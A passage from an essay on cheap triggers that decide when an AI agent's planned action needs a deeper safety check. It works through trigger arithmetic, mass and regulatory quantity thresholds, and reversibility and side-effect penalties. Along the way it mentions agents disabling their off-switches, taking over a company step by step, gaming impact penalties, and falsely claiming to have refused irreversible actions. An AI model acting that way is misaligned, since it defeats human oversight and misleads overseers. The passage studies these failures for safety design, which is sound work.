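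The agent should therefore check every action that could cause a loss of this size, so the trigger only needs to test L. Yudkowsky's trigger mostly does this, since it responds to actions that might have large, irreversible consequences. It saves computation only if the agent can easily rule out an enormous loss for most actions. That may be possible for a program that can only read one file and has no internet connection, but it is harder for an agent with access to a company's servers.

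Here p should be how much the action raises the chance of harm compared with not acting. Far-fetched catastrophes then cancel out, as they did with Greaves's dictator, and the agent can open a bottle of Coke without a deep check. An agent about to release a program that copies itself has a specific reason to expect more harm from acting, but it still doesn't know p.

Even a plan that passes the deep check may be too risky. Suppose the check catches 99 percent of harmful plans, and the plan would bring a benefit of 50. If p is 1 in a billion, passing the check reduces the expected loss from 1,000 to 10, and the agent can go ahead. If p is 1 in a million, passing reduces it from 1,000,000 to 10,000, and the agent should still abandon the plan. An agent that can't tell these cases apart needs another basis for deciding, such as an injunction against that kind of action.

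### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose an agent considers 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A deep check uses 20 units of resources and is always correct, so checking every action uses 200,000 units.

A trigger costs 1 per action and has miss and false-alarm rates of 5 percent each. Running it on all 10,000 actions costs 10,000. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 harmful actions and 499.5 of the 9,990 harmless ones, and deep checks on those 509 cost 10,180, at 20 each. The total is 20,180, about a tenth of the cost of deep-checking every action, but an average of 0.5 harmful actions go unchecked.

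The two-stage scheme saves 179,820 and lets through half a harmful action, so it is better than checking everything only if a miss costs less than 359,640. If harm is cheap enough, doing no checks at all is better still:

| Method | Cost of checking | Harmful actions let through | Total if each costs 1,000 | Total if each costs 100,000 | Total if each costs 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
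| Trigger, then deep check | 20,180 | 0.5 | 20,680 | 70,180 | 520,180 |
| Deep check on everything | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |

The two-stage scheme is the cheapest of the three when a harmful action costs between about 2,100 and 360,000. The trigger sorts actions into two groups with very different risks. Before it runs, each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. Afterwards, the chance is about 1 in 54 for a flagged action and 1 in 19,000 for an unflagged one.

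The upper limit depends heavily on the base rate and the miss rate. In this table the false-alarm rate stays at 5 percent:

| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Miss rate | Harmful actions let through | Cost per miss above which checking everything is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 3,599,640 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 359,640 |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 35,640 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 3,240 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 1,798,120 |
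| 10 | 20% | 2 | 89,925 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 | 35,982 |

A trigger is most useful when harm is rare, because most deep checks would then find nothing. If one action in ten is harmful, the same trigger lets through 50 harmful actions, and checking everything becomes better even when the loss from each one is quite modest. Attackers can raise the share of harmful actions by deliberately submitting them, so a trigger that was good enough for an agent's own accidents may not be good enough for attacks.

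All harmful actions count equally in these figures. If nine of the ten each cause a loss of 1,000 and the tenth causes a loss of 3 million, the trigger's value depends almost entirely on whether it catches the tenth, and the overall miss rate is a poor indicator of that.

### Why the trigger should tolerate false alarms

A false alarm costs only one deep check, but nothing later can repair a miss by the trigger. The share of harmful actions that the whole system catches is

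(1 − miss rate of the trigger) × d

If the trigger misses 20 percent of harmful actions, the system can catch at most 80 percent of them, even with a perfect deep check. If the deep check catches only 90 percent of the harmful actions it examines, the system catches at most 72 percent.

Designers can often reduce misses by making the trigger more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms. Suppose a more sensitive setting lowers the miss rate from 5 to 1 percent and raises the false-alarm rate from 5 to 30 percent. The agent then runs about 3,007 deep checks instead of 509, and the total checking cost rises from 20,180 to 70,138. If each miss costs 300,000, the total expected cost still falls, from 170,180 to 100,138. The more sensitive setting has the lower expected cost whenever a miss costs more than about 125,000.

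In this example, even a trigger that flagged half of all harmless actions would cost 45 percent less than checking everything. The acceptable false-alarm rate is lower if a person does the deep check. A reviewer who sees 3,000 flagged actions, of which 10 are harmful, may start approving them without reading them. If the reviewer then catches only 80 percent of the harmful ones, about two get through, four times as many as with the original trigger and an attentive reviewer.

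Another way to reduce misses is to use two triggers and run the deep check if either flags the action. If each has a 5 percent miss rate and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.25 percent of harmful actions, but the false-alarm rate rises to just under 10 percent. The total checking cost is 39,680, and the second trigger is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about 41,000. If both triggers measure size, though, both will probably miss a small harmful action, so the second adds little.

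This assumes that the designer knows the miss rate, which is hard to measure when harm is rare. To find misses, the designer has to run deep checks on unflagged actions too. Checking all 10,000 actions would reveal only 10 harmful ones, and even if the trigger had flagged all 10, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 26 percent. Finding 100 harmful actions would take about 100,000 deep checks, at a cost of 2 million. If the trigger had missed 5 of those 100, its true miss rate could still be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent, so the loss at which the designer should check everything instead of relying on the trigger could be anywhere from 160,000 to 900,000.

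## Does the amount of matter affected show how large the consequences are?

Unlike the triggers in the last section's examples, Yudkowsky's own example, the number of grams of matter an action affects, has no measured miss rate. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* says that only some of an agent's triggers would measure the amount of matter affected, so the proposal could work without this one. But mass is about the easiest thing for an agent to measure, so it is a good first test of whether simple signals can tell an agent when to look further ahead.

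### What counts as affected?

When a dam operator presses the button that opens a floodgate, their finger moves about 10 grams of plastic. A motor then lifts a 50-tonne steel gate, and 100 million tonnes of water begin to leave the reservoir, picking up soil, cars and houses. The amount of matter affected could be anything from 10 grams to more than 10^14 grams, depending on where you stop counting.

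The agent can count the button's 10 grams without predicting anything, but that figure doesn't indicate a flood. Counting the water would be more useful, but the agent would first have to predict what the button will do, and the trigger was supposed to help it decide whether such a prediction was worth making. A designer might compromise by counting whatever moves in the next ten seconds. That would catch the floodgate, because thousands of tonnes of water could pass through in that time, but it would miss an email that someone acts on tomorrow.

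Taken literally, "affected" covers everything. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, notes that a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon towards it at roughly 4 × 10^-31 metres per second squared. A steady pull of that size would move the Moon about 2 × 10^-16 metres in a year, roughly an eighth of the width of a proton. A test that counts every gram an action influences would still have to include the whole Moon, about 7 × 10^25 grams, whenever somebody picks up a paper clip. Adding up how far all the atoms move has a similar problem, because the weather is chaotic and a sneeze eventually rearranges a great deal of air. Yudkowsky concluded that neither measure could pick out the unusually dangerous actions.

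The Alignment Forum's page on low-impact agents makes the same argument about penalties. These hypothetical AIs would avoid disasters by keeping all their side effects small. Every action, even switching a transistor, slightly influences everything in its future light cone, the region of space and time that a signal from the action could reach. If the penalty counts influences, every action receives the maximum penalty. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking, so the AI behaves as if it had no penalty.

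A trigger with this fault would err in the other direction and send every action to a deep check. In the last section's example of 10,000 actions, the agent would use 10,000 units of computing on the trigger and 200,000 on deep checks, 5 percent more than if it checked every action deeply without a trigger. This wastes computing, but it is much less dangerous than a penalty that does nothing.

The fault might not show up in early tests. An AI with a simple model of its surroundings will find few links between its actions and the rest of the world, so the measure will appear to work until the AI learns more physics and finds links to everything. A measure that adds up the movements of atoms could also fail in the opposite way, by falling to zero when the AI decides that the world contains only quarks. The weight of the objects an agent handles is more stable, because a refrigerator weighs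 100 kilograms under either theory.

### Can a neutral quantity stand in for what people care about?

Yudkowsky wanted a simple quantity for the agent to monitor because nobody can list everything that people care about. If that quantity always rose when an action had a large effect on anything people might care about, the agent could watch it without knowing what people value. Yudkowsky thought that aliens with very different minds could probably invent a measure of this kind, and that humans would also consider it safe. Mass looks like a candidate because aliens could measure it too.

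Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a problem with judging consequences by the amount of matter affected. In their example, an AI works out that it has pushed the Earth slightly off balance, which will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. By mass displaced, killing every human being would be trivial in comparison, because the world's 8 billion people weigh about 5 × 10^11 kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the Earth. They conclude that a designer must specify which changes matter to people, and that brings back much of the list that the neutral quantity was supposed to replace.

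This objection is serious for a penalty, which has to rank harms correctly, but less serious for a trigger, which only has to detect them. An action that moved 5 × 10^11 kilograms of people would exceed any plausible threshold, and it doesn't matter that moving a planet would exceed it by more. The gram test is more likely to miss a plan that kills everyone by releasing a microgram of something.

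### What a plan reveals about itself

The best reply in defense of the gram test uses Yudkowsky's own example, a plan to turn the solar system into computers. The agent can read the amount of matter, 2 × 10^33 grams, off the plan without predicting anything, because converting that matter is its chosen means, and a planner must represent its means in order to choose them. Everyone's death is a side effect that may appear nowhere in the plan, but the test can flag the plan from the mass alone. So the test can detect large intended means even though it can't detect unforeseen side effects.

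The quantities of matter given in plans for mines, reservoirs, motorways and forest clearance are also large. A large mass is some evidence of danger here, because most matter within easy reach is already part of somebody's house, farm or drinking water. A plan that uses a lot of it will probably take some that people need.

The reply is weaker when the plan is vague. The plan "Obtain more computing power until the proof is finished" doesn't specify how much matter would be affected. An agent that plans in such general steps and fills in the details later would have to run the trigger again each time it adds a detail.

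The result also depends on which part of the plan is tested. The practical way to convert a solar system is to build one small machine that makes copies of itself. If the first machine weighs one gram, the total would exceed the mass of the solar system after 111 doublings, which would take less than four months at one doubling a day, ignoring travel and fuel. A test applied only to the next action gives one gram, whereas using the largest quantity anywhere in the plan gives 2 × 10^33 grams and takes hardly any more computation.

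The Alignment Forum page suggests a similar use for impact measures. Even if operators can't simply tell an AI to keep its impact low, they could use a sound measure to list all of a plan's large impacts by size and ask about them. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2001 proposal, with people doing the deep check.

Using measured impact to trigger a closer look, rather than as a penalty, also avoids a bad incentive. An AI that must cure cancer with as little impact as possible could reduce its measured impact by killing enough people to keep the world's death rate where it was. A trigger gives the agent no such incentive, as long as the agent loses nothing when its plan is examined more closely.

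### Nine actions by weight

The table below sets the weight of what the agent itself moves against the harm that might follow. The figures are invented but realistic.

| Action | Matter moved directly | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Ship a cargo of wheat | 50,000 tonnes | Usually none |
| Pour the foundations of a house | 100 tonnes of concrete | Usually none |
| Drop a refrigerator from a window | 100 kilograms | One death |
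| Open a bottle of Coke | 500 grams | None |
| Press the button that opens a floodgate | 10 grams | Hundreds of deaths |
| Start a small machine that copies itself | 1 gram | No clear limit |
| Release a dangerous virus | 1 microgram | Millions of deaths |
| Email a factory an order to ship untested brakes | Almost nothing | Dozens of deaths |
| Delete the only encryption key to a hospital's records | Almost nothing | Loss of every patient's record |

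With a threshold of 50 kilograms, the test flags the wheat, the concrete and the refrigerator. It misses five of the six harmful actions and raises a false alarm about two of the three harmless ones, so tossing a coin would do better on both counts, on average. With a threshold of 1 gram, the test also catches the floodgate and the machine, but it flags the Coke and nearly everything else people do with their hands, and still misses the virus, the email and the key.

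These cases were chosen to be hard, so the 83 percent miss rate doesn't show how well the test would perform in ordinary work. The test might work quite well for a removal robot, because it handles heavy things all day and most of the accidents it could cause involve dropping them. The test would be useless for a software agent, because its actions move hardly any matter.

Mass fails to predict the size of the consequences in this table for three reasons. One is stored energy. Pressing the button takes about a hundredth of a joule. If the water falls 50 metres on average, it releases about 5 × 10^13 joules, five thousand trillion times as much. The operator supplies none of the energy that does the damage, so nothing about the press indicates how large the damage will be. Striking a match in a dry forest and releasing the handbrake of a parked lorry are similar. The refrigerator's weight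 is informative because the object the robot lets go of is the one that hits the pedestrian.

The amount of matter affected is also a poor guide to the consequences of conveying information. The instructions "Ship the tested brakes" and "Ship the untested brakes" differ by two letters, and both send the same lorries down the same roads. The harm depends on what the reader does next. Counting gigabytes of memory, as Yudkowsky also suggested, has the same weakness. Deleting a 32-byte encryption key can make 10 terabytes of records unreadable.

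The remaining reason is replication. When something doubles repeatedly, the starting amount hardly matters. A one-kilogram self-copying machine would need only ten fewer doublings than a one-gram machine to outweigh the solar system. A microgram of virus may contain a billion particles, and infecting one person can be enough to start an epidemic.

A little algebra shows what the gram test needs. Suppose a gram of some material can do at most H units of harm, and the designer will tolerate at most L units from an unchecked action. The test is then safe with a threshold of

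T = L / H

Any amount below T can do less than L of harm. For a given kind of poison, H may be large, but it is finite, so T is small but more than zero. For the virus, the email and the floodgate button, no useful value of H exists, and the only safe threshold is zero. A single threshold for all matter has to use the H of the most dangerous material, so it flags everything. The gram test therefore works only if the world is divided into classes, each with its own ceiling on the harm a gram can do. Safety law has used quantity thresholds for decades and has developed in much this way.

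### Tonnes of chemicals

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, governs chemicals made in the EU or imported into it. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it, and the information it must supply grows with the tonnage. These were the requirements of Article 12 as it stood in January 2020:

| Tonnes a year, per company | Information required |
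|---|---|
| 1 or more | Basic data. For older substances with no warning signs, physical and chemical properties only |
| 10 or more | Further data on toxicity and effects on the environment |
| 100 or more | Also proposals for longer and more expensive tests |
| 1,000 or more | Also proposals for the most demanding tests |

From 10 tonnes upwards, the company must also write a chemical safety report, according to the Northern Irish regulator HSENI. When a company's output reaches the next band, it must immediately tell the European Chemicals Agency what extra information it needs. Crossing a threshold therefore obliges somebody to find out more about the substance, but doesn't ban it. The authorities can restrict it later if the findings are bad.

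The European Union explains in the regulation's preamble that tonnage provides "an indication of the potential for exposure" of people and the environment, and that a company handling a large volume can better afford the tests. Scientific research normally uses less than a tonne a year, so a one-tonne threshold leaves out most laboratories. The quantities therefore partly reflect danger and partly who can pay, and an agent's designer would have to separate the two.

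A chemical's harm depends on its toxicity as well as on exposure. By tonnage alone, a company could make 900 kilograms a year of a potent poison without registering it, while another making 1,100 tonnes of something mild would face the longest list of tests. Tonnage is also only a rough guide to exposure, since fifty tonnes used up inside a sealed reactor may reach fewer people than two tonnes of a kitchen spray. Polymers were exempt from registration at any tonnage until regulators could find a practical way to select the risky ones. Because each company counts only its own tonnes, the combined total can be much larger than any one company's figure.

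REACH deals with some of this by pairing the quantity with a hazard class. The regulation phased in registration for substances already on the market, and the worst had to come first. According to the Cyprus Ministry of Labour's *What applies after 31.5.2018*, the deadline of November 2010 applied to substances made or imported in these amounts:

| Kind of substance | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|
| Most substances | 1,000 |
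| Very toxic to aquatic life, with possible long-term effects | 100 |
| Known or presumed to cause cancer, mutations or reproductive harm | 1 |

A kilogram of a carcinogen thus counted as much as a tonne of an ordinary chemical. The information requirements also depend on more than quantity at the lowest tonnages. A company with 1 to 10 tonnes of an older substance can file a reduced set of information only if the substance shows no signs of serious hazard and is not a hazardous substance with widespread uses. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) takes companies through that decision. Under separate powers, REACH can require authorisation for the most dangerous substances, or restrict them, with no general minimum tonnage.

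These classes depend on already knowing something about the substance. A company that has never tested its chemical may have no evidence that the chemical causes cancer, and the law will treat it as ordinary until the tonnage is high enough to require the tests.

### Kilograms of nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. It plans this work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear bomb can't be ruled out:

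| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Less enriched uranium, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

Inspectors aim to detect the loss of one significant quantity before anyone could turn it into a weapon. That gives them about a month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium and about a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing. The significant quantity is also smaller for the more dangerous material.

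The agency also uses a formula that combines hazard with weight. For uranium enriched to at least 1 percent, it multiplies the kilograms by the square of the enrichment to get "effective kilograms". A hundred kilograms of reactor fuel at 5 percent count as 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 effective kilograms, and the same weight at 90 percent counts as 81. Under the agency's standard agreement, a site that holds and processes no more than 5 effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year.

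Mass is an unusually good guide here because of the physics. A nuclear explosion needs a chain reaction, and too small a piece of plutonium can't sustain one. The danger of an explosion doesn't just shrink with the amount, as with a poison, but disappears below a certain point. (A few grams of plutonium could still contaminate a building, which the significant quantity is not designed to prevent.)

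Even so, the IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kilograms, is disputable. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms. The figure includes an allowance for material lost during manufacture, but critics have long argued that a skilled bomb-maker would need much less. A threshold based on what a typical adversary can do will be too high for an expert one.

Measurement error can also hide large consequences from an agent that tracks the amount of matter affected. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. A thief could gradually take enough for several bombs without the loss exceeding that uncertainty. Inspectors at such plants also rely on cameras, seals and samples because weighing alone can't rule out theft.

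The most serious miss came to light after the Gulf War of 1991, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium, alongside the declared material they had been checking. The size of the threshold was not the cause, because a quantity test works only on matter that somebody presents for counting. Safeguards have since become broader, and IAEA (2022) describes "a greater emphasis on 'State as a whole' considerations" since 2001. An agent that measures only the objects its plan mentions can likewise miss effects on other objects.

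### Litres of culture

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has rules for work with recombinant organisms, which are organisms that scientists have given new genetic material. NIH (2024) sorts experiments into six categories, from those that are exempt to those that need the NIH director's approval. According to Tennessee Tech's *TTU Guide to the NIH Guidelines*, an experiment that involves growing more than 10 litres of culture needs approval from a local biosafety committee before it starts.

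The scientist must tell the committee where the DNA came from, what the inserted sequence is, which organism will carry it, what protein it will make, if any, and how the laboratory will contain it. For large-scale work, meaning more than 10 litres, NIH's *Appendix K-I. Selection of Physical Containment Levels* sets out four containment levels, matched to the degree of hazard. Volume therefore determines whether the large-scale rules apply, while their strictness depends on the organism.

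The first version of the guidelines, in 1976, explained that large volumes were treated differently because the chance of an escape normally rises with the scale of the work. Ten litres is roughly the dividing line between a laboratory flask and an industrial fermenter, which has pumps and pipes and can spill large amounts.

Volume is a poor measure of how many organisms are present. One litre with 10 billion cells per millilitre contains the same number of cells as 100 litres with 100 million per millilitre. NIH accounts for this in its rules for HIV, which require the second-highest level of laboratory containment for concentrated preparations as well as industrial volumes. Ordinary clinical samples need only the level below.

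Microbes can multiply, so their initial number is not the main danger either. The guidelines therefore ignore volume for the most dangerous microbes, and a scientist who modifies one in the highest risk group must use the highest level of containment even for a single drop. For toxins, the guidelines set a separate threshold based on potency. Scientists need permission from both the NIH and the local committee before cloning the gene for a toxin that kills half of the animals tested at a dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For a 70-kilogram person, that dose would be 7 micrograms, so one gram would contain more than 140,000 doses.

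The 10-litre line was still in force in June 2026, when Middle Tennessee State University listed it in a summary for its researchers (MTSU (2026) applies it to any "viable organisms" with recombinant material). It may not last much longer. In August 2026 the NIH published a draft replacement in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which has three tiers of approval, none of them based on volume:

| Who must approve | Examples |
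|---|---|
| The NIH and the full local committee | New microbes that nobody has yet assigned a risk group or containment level |
| The full local committee | Unmodified microbes from the two highest risk groups |
| One member or a few members of the committee | Unmodified microbes from the second-lowest risk group, well-understood cell lines |

The draft now lists large volumes among the things that can change the risk of an experiment, along with sharp instruments and procedures that create aerosols. It also describes the risks of many proteins as more like those of chemicals, because proteins can't replicate. Its guidance for toxins is to consider the amount as well as the potency. This fits the formula for T, which suggests that quantity remains useful for things that don't multiply but loses its importance for things that do.

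The draft would also cover natural microbes that cause disease in people, which the current guidelines can miss. A table of changes in NIH (2026) shows that the current guidelines apply to a technique, the use of recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A laboratory could grow 50 litres of a dangerous natural virus without falling under them, though other safety rules might apply. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for the fall of 2026, and under the draft the policy would take effect six months after publication.

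US policy on the most dangerous experiments has moved even further from simple tests. In July 2026 the White House replaced older rules built around a limited list of microbes. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the new test is whether research could seriously harm society through one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily or infect new species. Anyone can look up a name on a list in seconds, but the list missed too much dangerous work on microbes that weren't on it. The government accepted a test that covers this work, even though it requires scientists to predict what an experiment might produce.

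### Giving each class of thing its own threshold

A designer could improve the gram test by copying the pairing of hazard and quantity. A household robot might use thresholds like these:

| What the action handles | Amount that calls for a deep check |
|---|---|
| Furniture, gravel and other inert solids | 50 kilograms |
| Fuel | 1 kilogram |
| Poisons | Depends on potency |
| Anything that can copy itself | Any amount |
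| Controls for large machines or stores of energy | Any amount |
| Anything the robot can't identify | Any amount |

Substances vary enormously in potency. The dose of table salt that kills half of the rats tested is about 3 grams per kilogram of body weight, 30 million times the NIH's cutoff for toxins. If 1 kilogram were the right threshold for salt, the equivalent threshold for a toxin at that cutoff would be about 33 micrograms.

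The last row follows the NIH's draft, which warns that a microbe's absence from the lists does not make it low-risk. Without that row, anything the designer forgot would fall into the class with the most permissive threshold. The row also means that a robot that recognises few things will run many deep checks, so how many checks the test avoids depends on how well the robot recognises what is in front of it. Yudkowsky's worry that machines might be bad at recognising danger therefore applies to the improved test too.

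On the nine actions, these thresholds catch the floodgate, the self-copying machine and the virus as well as the refrigerator, which reduces the misses from five to two. The false alarms don't change if the robot treats wheat as an inert solid. The thresholds still miss the email about the brakes and the deleted key. Adding a row for messages and data, with a threshold of zero, would catch both, but it would also trigger a deep check for every email and every deleted file. Counting bytes can't narrow down which ones to check, because the harmless message about tested brakes is only two letters shorter than the dangerous one.

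## What else could a cheap trigger look at?

Even with a separate threshold for each class of thing, the gram test missed the email about untested brakes and the deletion of a hospital's only encryption key. Both actions are hard to reverse, and an agent can know that without predicting who will be hurt. Reversibility is therefore one alternative to weight, and researchers have tried several others. For each signal, a designer needs to know whether the agent can read it before acting, whether it correlates with harm, and which harmful actions it misses.

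### Can the agent put things back?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define how reachable a state y is from a state x:

R(x, y) = the highest average value of g^N that the agent can achieve

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes from x to y, and g is a discount factor. If g is 0.9, the state before a file was deleted scores 0.81 if the agent can restore the file in two steps, 0.12 if that takes 20 steps, and 0 if the file is gone for good. If g is 1, R is the agent's best chance of ever reaching y. The formula counts steps but not expense, so wrecking a car could look easy to reverse if the agent can buy a new one in a few steps. *Revisable by Design* (2026) avoids this by also counting an action as irreversible if undoing it costs too much.

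Software agents can quickly check whether an action can be undone, because people can rate each tool in advance. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes, from R0 for actions that change nothing to R4 for actions such as sending information to outsiders. They put 62 percent of the tools in R0 and 21 percent in R4, and unrecognised tools also count as R4. An exact undo requires a full record of the earlier state and the ability to restore it without anyone's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

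Assigning the ratings takes judgement. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with suggestions from an AI, only 75 of the new ratings matched the original class, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter.

Reversibility is a rough guide to harm. Opening a bottle of Coke and breaking eggs for an omelette are irreversible but harmless, so a strict test raises many false alarms. The test also doesn't distinguish small losses from large ones. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, an agent makes the starting state unreachable whether it breaks one vase or a hundred.

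The test also misses harm done by reversible means. An agent that switches off a hospital's electricity can switch it back on an hour later, but that won't revive a patient whose ventilator stopped. A disaster can consist entirely of reversible steps. Suppose an agent takes over a company by changing one password at a time. A test of what the agent can undo would pass every step, because the agent could change each password back, even though the owners couldn't.

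Undoing an action can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime. Deleting a database table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also destroyed a row that another user had added.

An agent that refuses every action it can't undo will also fail at ordinary work. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave each tool call a reversibility score from 0 to 1 and blocked any call below 0.8. Calls with side effects outside the system scored 0. They tested six models on simulated customer service in three industries, and average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and industry. One small model improved from 0.351 to 0.462 on airline tasks, while a larger one fell from 0.455 to 0.213 in retail. These scores measure completed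 tasks, not prevented harm, but they show how much blocking can interfere with ordinary work. If a low reversibility score had led to a deep check instead, the larger model could have gone ahead with the harmless calls.

The check must also run before the action, and an agent's own account of what it did can't replace it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) found that some agents took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

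### Counting the options an action removes

Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to distinguish small losses from large ones. It compares the state x₁ after an action with the state x₀ that would have followed from doing nothing:

penalty = average over all states z of max(R(x₀, z) − R(x₁, z), 0)

Suppose a robot stands to the left of a crate in a corridor of four cells, numbered from left to right. It can push the crate to the right but can't pull it or climb over it. Write (1, 2) for the robot in cell 1 and the crate in cell 2. There are six possible positions:

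| Position | What the robot can still reach | Number of positions |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Everything | 6 |
| (2, 3) | Everything except (1, 2) | 5 |
| (3, 4) | (1, 4), (2, 4) and (3, 4) | 3 |

With g equal to 1, pushing the crate from cell 2 to cell 3 removes one option in six, for a penalty of 0.17. Pushing it on to cell 4 removes two more, for a penalty of 0.33. A test that checks only whether the robot can return to its previous position gives both pushes the maximum penalty of 1.

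Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference in a small simulated room where a box blocked the way to a goal. The short route pushed the box into a corner, where it could not be moved again, and a slightly longer route left it movable. Neither push could be fully undone, so agents with a simple reversibility penalty were penalized either way and took the short route, while agents with relative reachability took the longer one.

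Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the idea from reaching states to pursuing goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some auxiliary goals that it never has to pursue. It penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward for auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as it can. The agent maximizes its ordinary reward minus λ × penalty / scale. Here λ sets how cautious the agent is, and the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing.

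The robot is at (2, 3) and the discount factor is 0.9, so 1 point at every step forever is worth 10. One auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the crate is in cell 3, and the other gives 1 point for each step the robot is in cell 1.

| Action | Value for the crate goal | Value for the robot goal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 10 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Walk left | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Push right | 1 | 7.29 | 9.81 |

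After a push, the crate goal gives 1 point for the current step and none after that. The scale is 18.1, so with Turner and colleagues' usual λ of 0.67, the penalty is 0.36 points for pushing and 0.03 points for walking left. The robot should push only if doing so gains more than 0.36 points on its real task.

The formula penalizes gains as well as losses, so walking left incurs a penalty even though it leaves the robot better placed. Turner and colleagues penalized gains because an agent that stops people from switching it off keeps more options, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

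They tested the method in five small gridworlds, using random auxiliary goals:

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, one-step comparison | Attainable utility, nine-step comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its own off-switch | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
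| Saving a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

This version of relative reachability failed with the vase because it compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted. The vase breaks in that world, so the agent collected its reward for rescuing the vase and then caused it to break. Krakovna and colleagues later removed this incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing for one step.

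### Effects that arrive later

The off-switch shows why delayed effects are difficult. The agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because an agent pursuing that goal would disable the switch on the next step. The two actions therefore differ by 1 point in a one-step comparison, although the real choice is between staying on and being shut down.

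Turner and colleagues fixed this by simulating both branches to step 9, with the agent doing nothing after its first action. At step 9 the agent is on in one branch and off in the other, so the penalty is large. Krakovna and colleagues did the same for a vase placed on a conveyor belt, which is intact when the agent lets go but breaks some steps later.

This makes the score slower to compute, because the agent must run a simulation for each action it considers. The agent also needs a world model accurate enough for these simulations, and both groups gave their agents a perfect one. With these requirements, the score is closer to a short deep check than to a trigger.

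Comparing an action with doing nothing can also be misleading. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving on a winding road would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would mean a crash. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna described an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. From then on, doing nothing means leaving the door open to burglars, so the one-step comparison penalizes closing it. A trigger based on this comparison would miss the spilled coffee and raise a false alarm when the agent closed the door.

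### Forecasts stored as numbers

Once the agent has the Q values in the corridor table, it can compare two actions with a few subtractions. But each Q condenses a forecast into one number, and computing it required working out where the robot and the crate could end up many steps later.

Turner and colleagues' agents learned these numbers over 6,000 practice episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. Later work relied on learning even more. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used SafeLife, a game in which small disturbances can spread chaotically, and found that a single random auxiliary goal was enough to avoid many side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that this goal was the output of a neural network trained on random exploration.

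This is a sensible way to make a trigger fast, since the agent does the slow prediction in advance and looks up the answer when it needs to act. But the stored number stays the same when the world changes. Suppose the robot trained in a corridor where a colleague always brought the crate back. It would have learned that pushing the crate does almost no harm, and it would keep pushing in a corridor where nobody brings it back.

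The agent can also overlook the loss of options it has never discovered. Krakovna and colleagues' agents assumed that one state could not lead to another until they had seen a route between the two, so losing access to a state they had never learned they could reach added nothing to their penalty. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes a similar problem with networks that learn to recognise reversible actions. These networks train on the agent's own history, so they can mislabel actions that the agent rarely tries, and they cover only a fixed number of steps ahead.

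Scale is another obstacle, because exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. The kitchen with thirty yes-or-no facts has about a billion states and therefore about 10^18 pairs. Attainable utility requires only one set of values per auxiliary goal, and five random goals were enough in Turner and colleagues' simplest gridworld.

Naiff and Goel's objection to the gram test, that a designer must specify which changes matter to people, applies to these scores too. Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and free of human values. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, which nobody minds unless the water is special, in which case someone may mind a great deal. Designers can specify what matters by giving more weight to the options that people value.

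### Is the action new?

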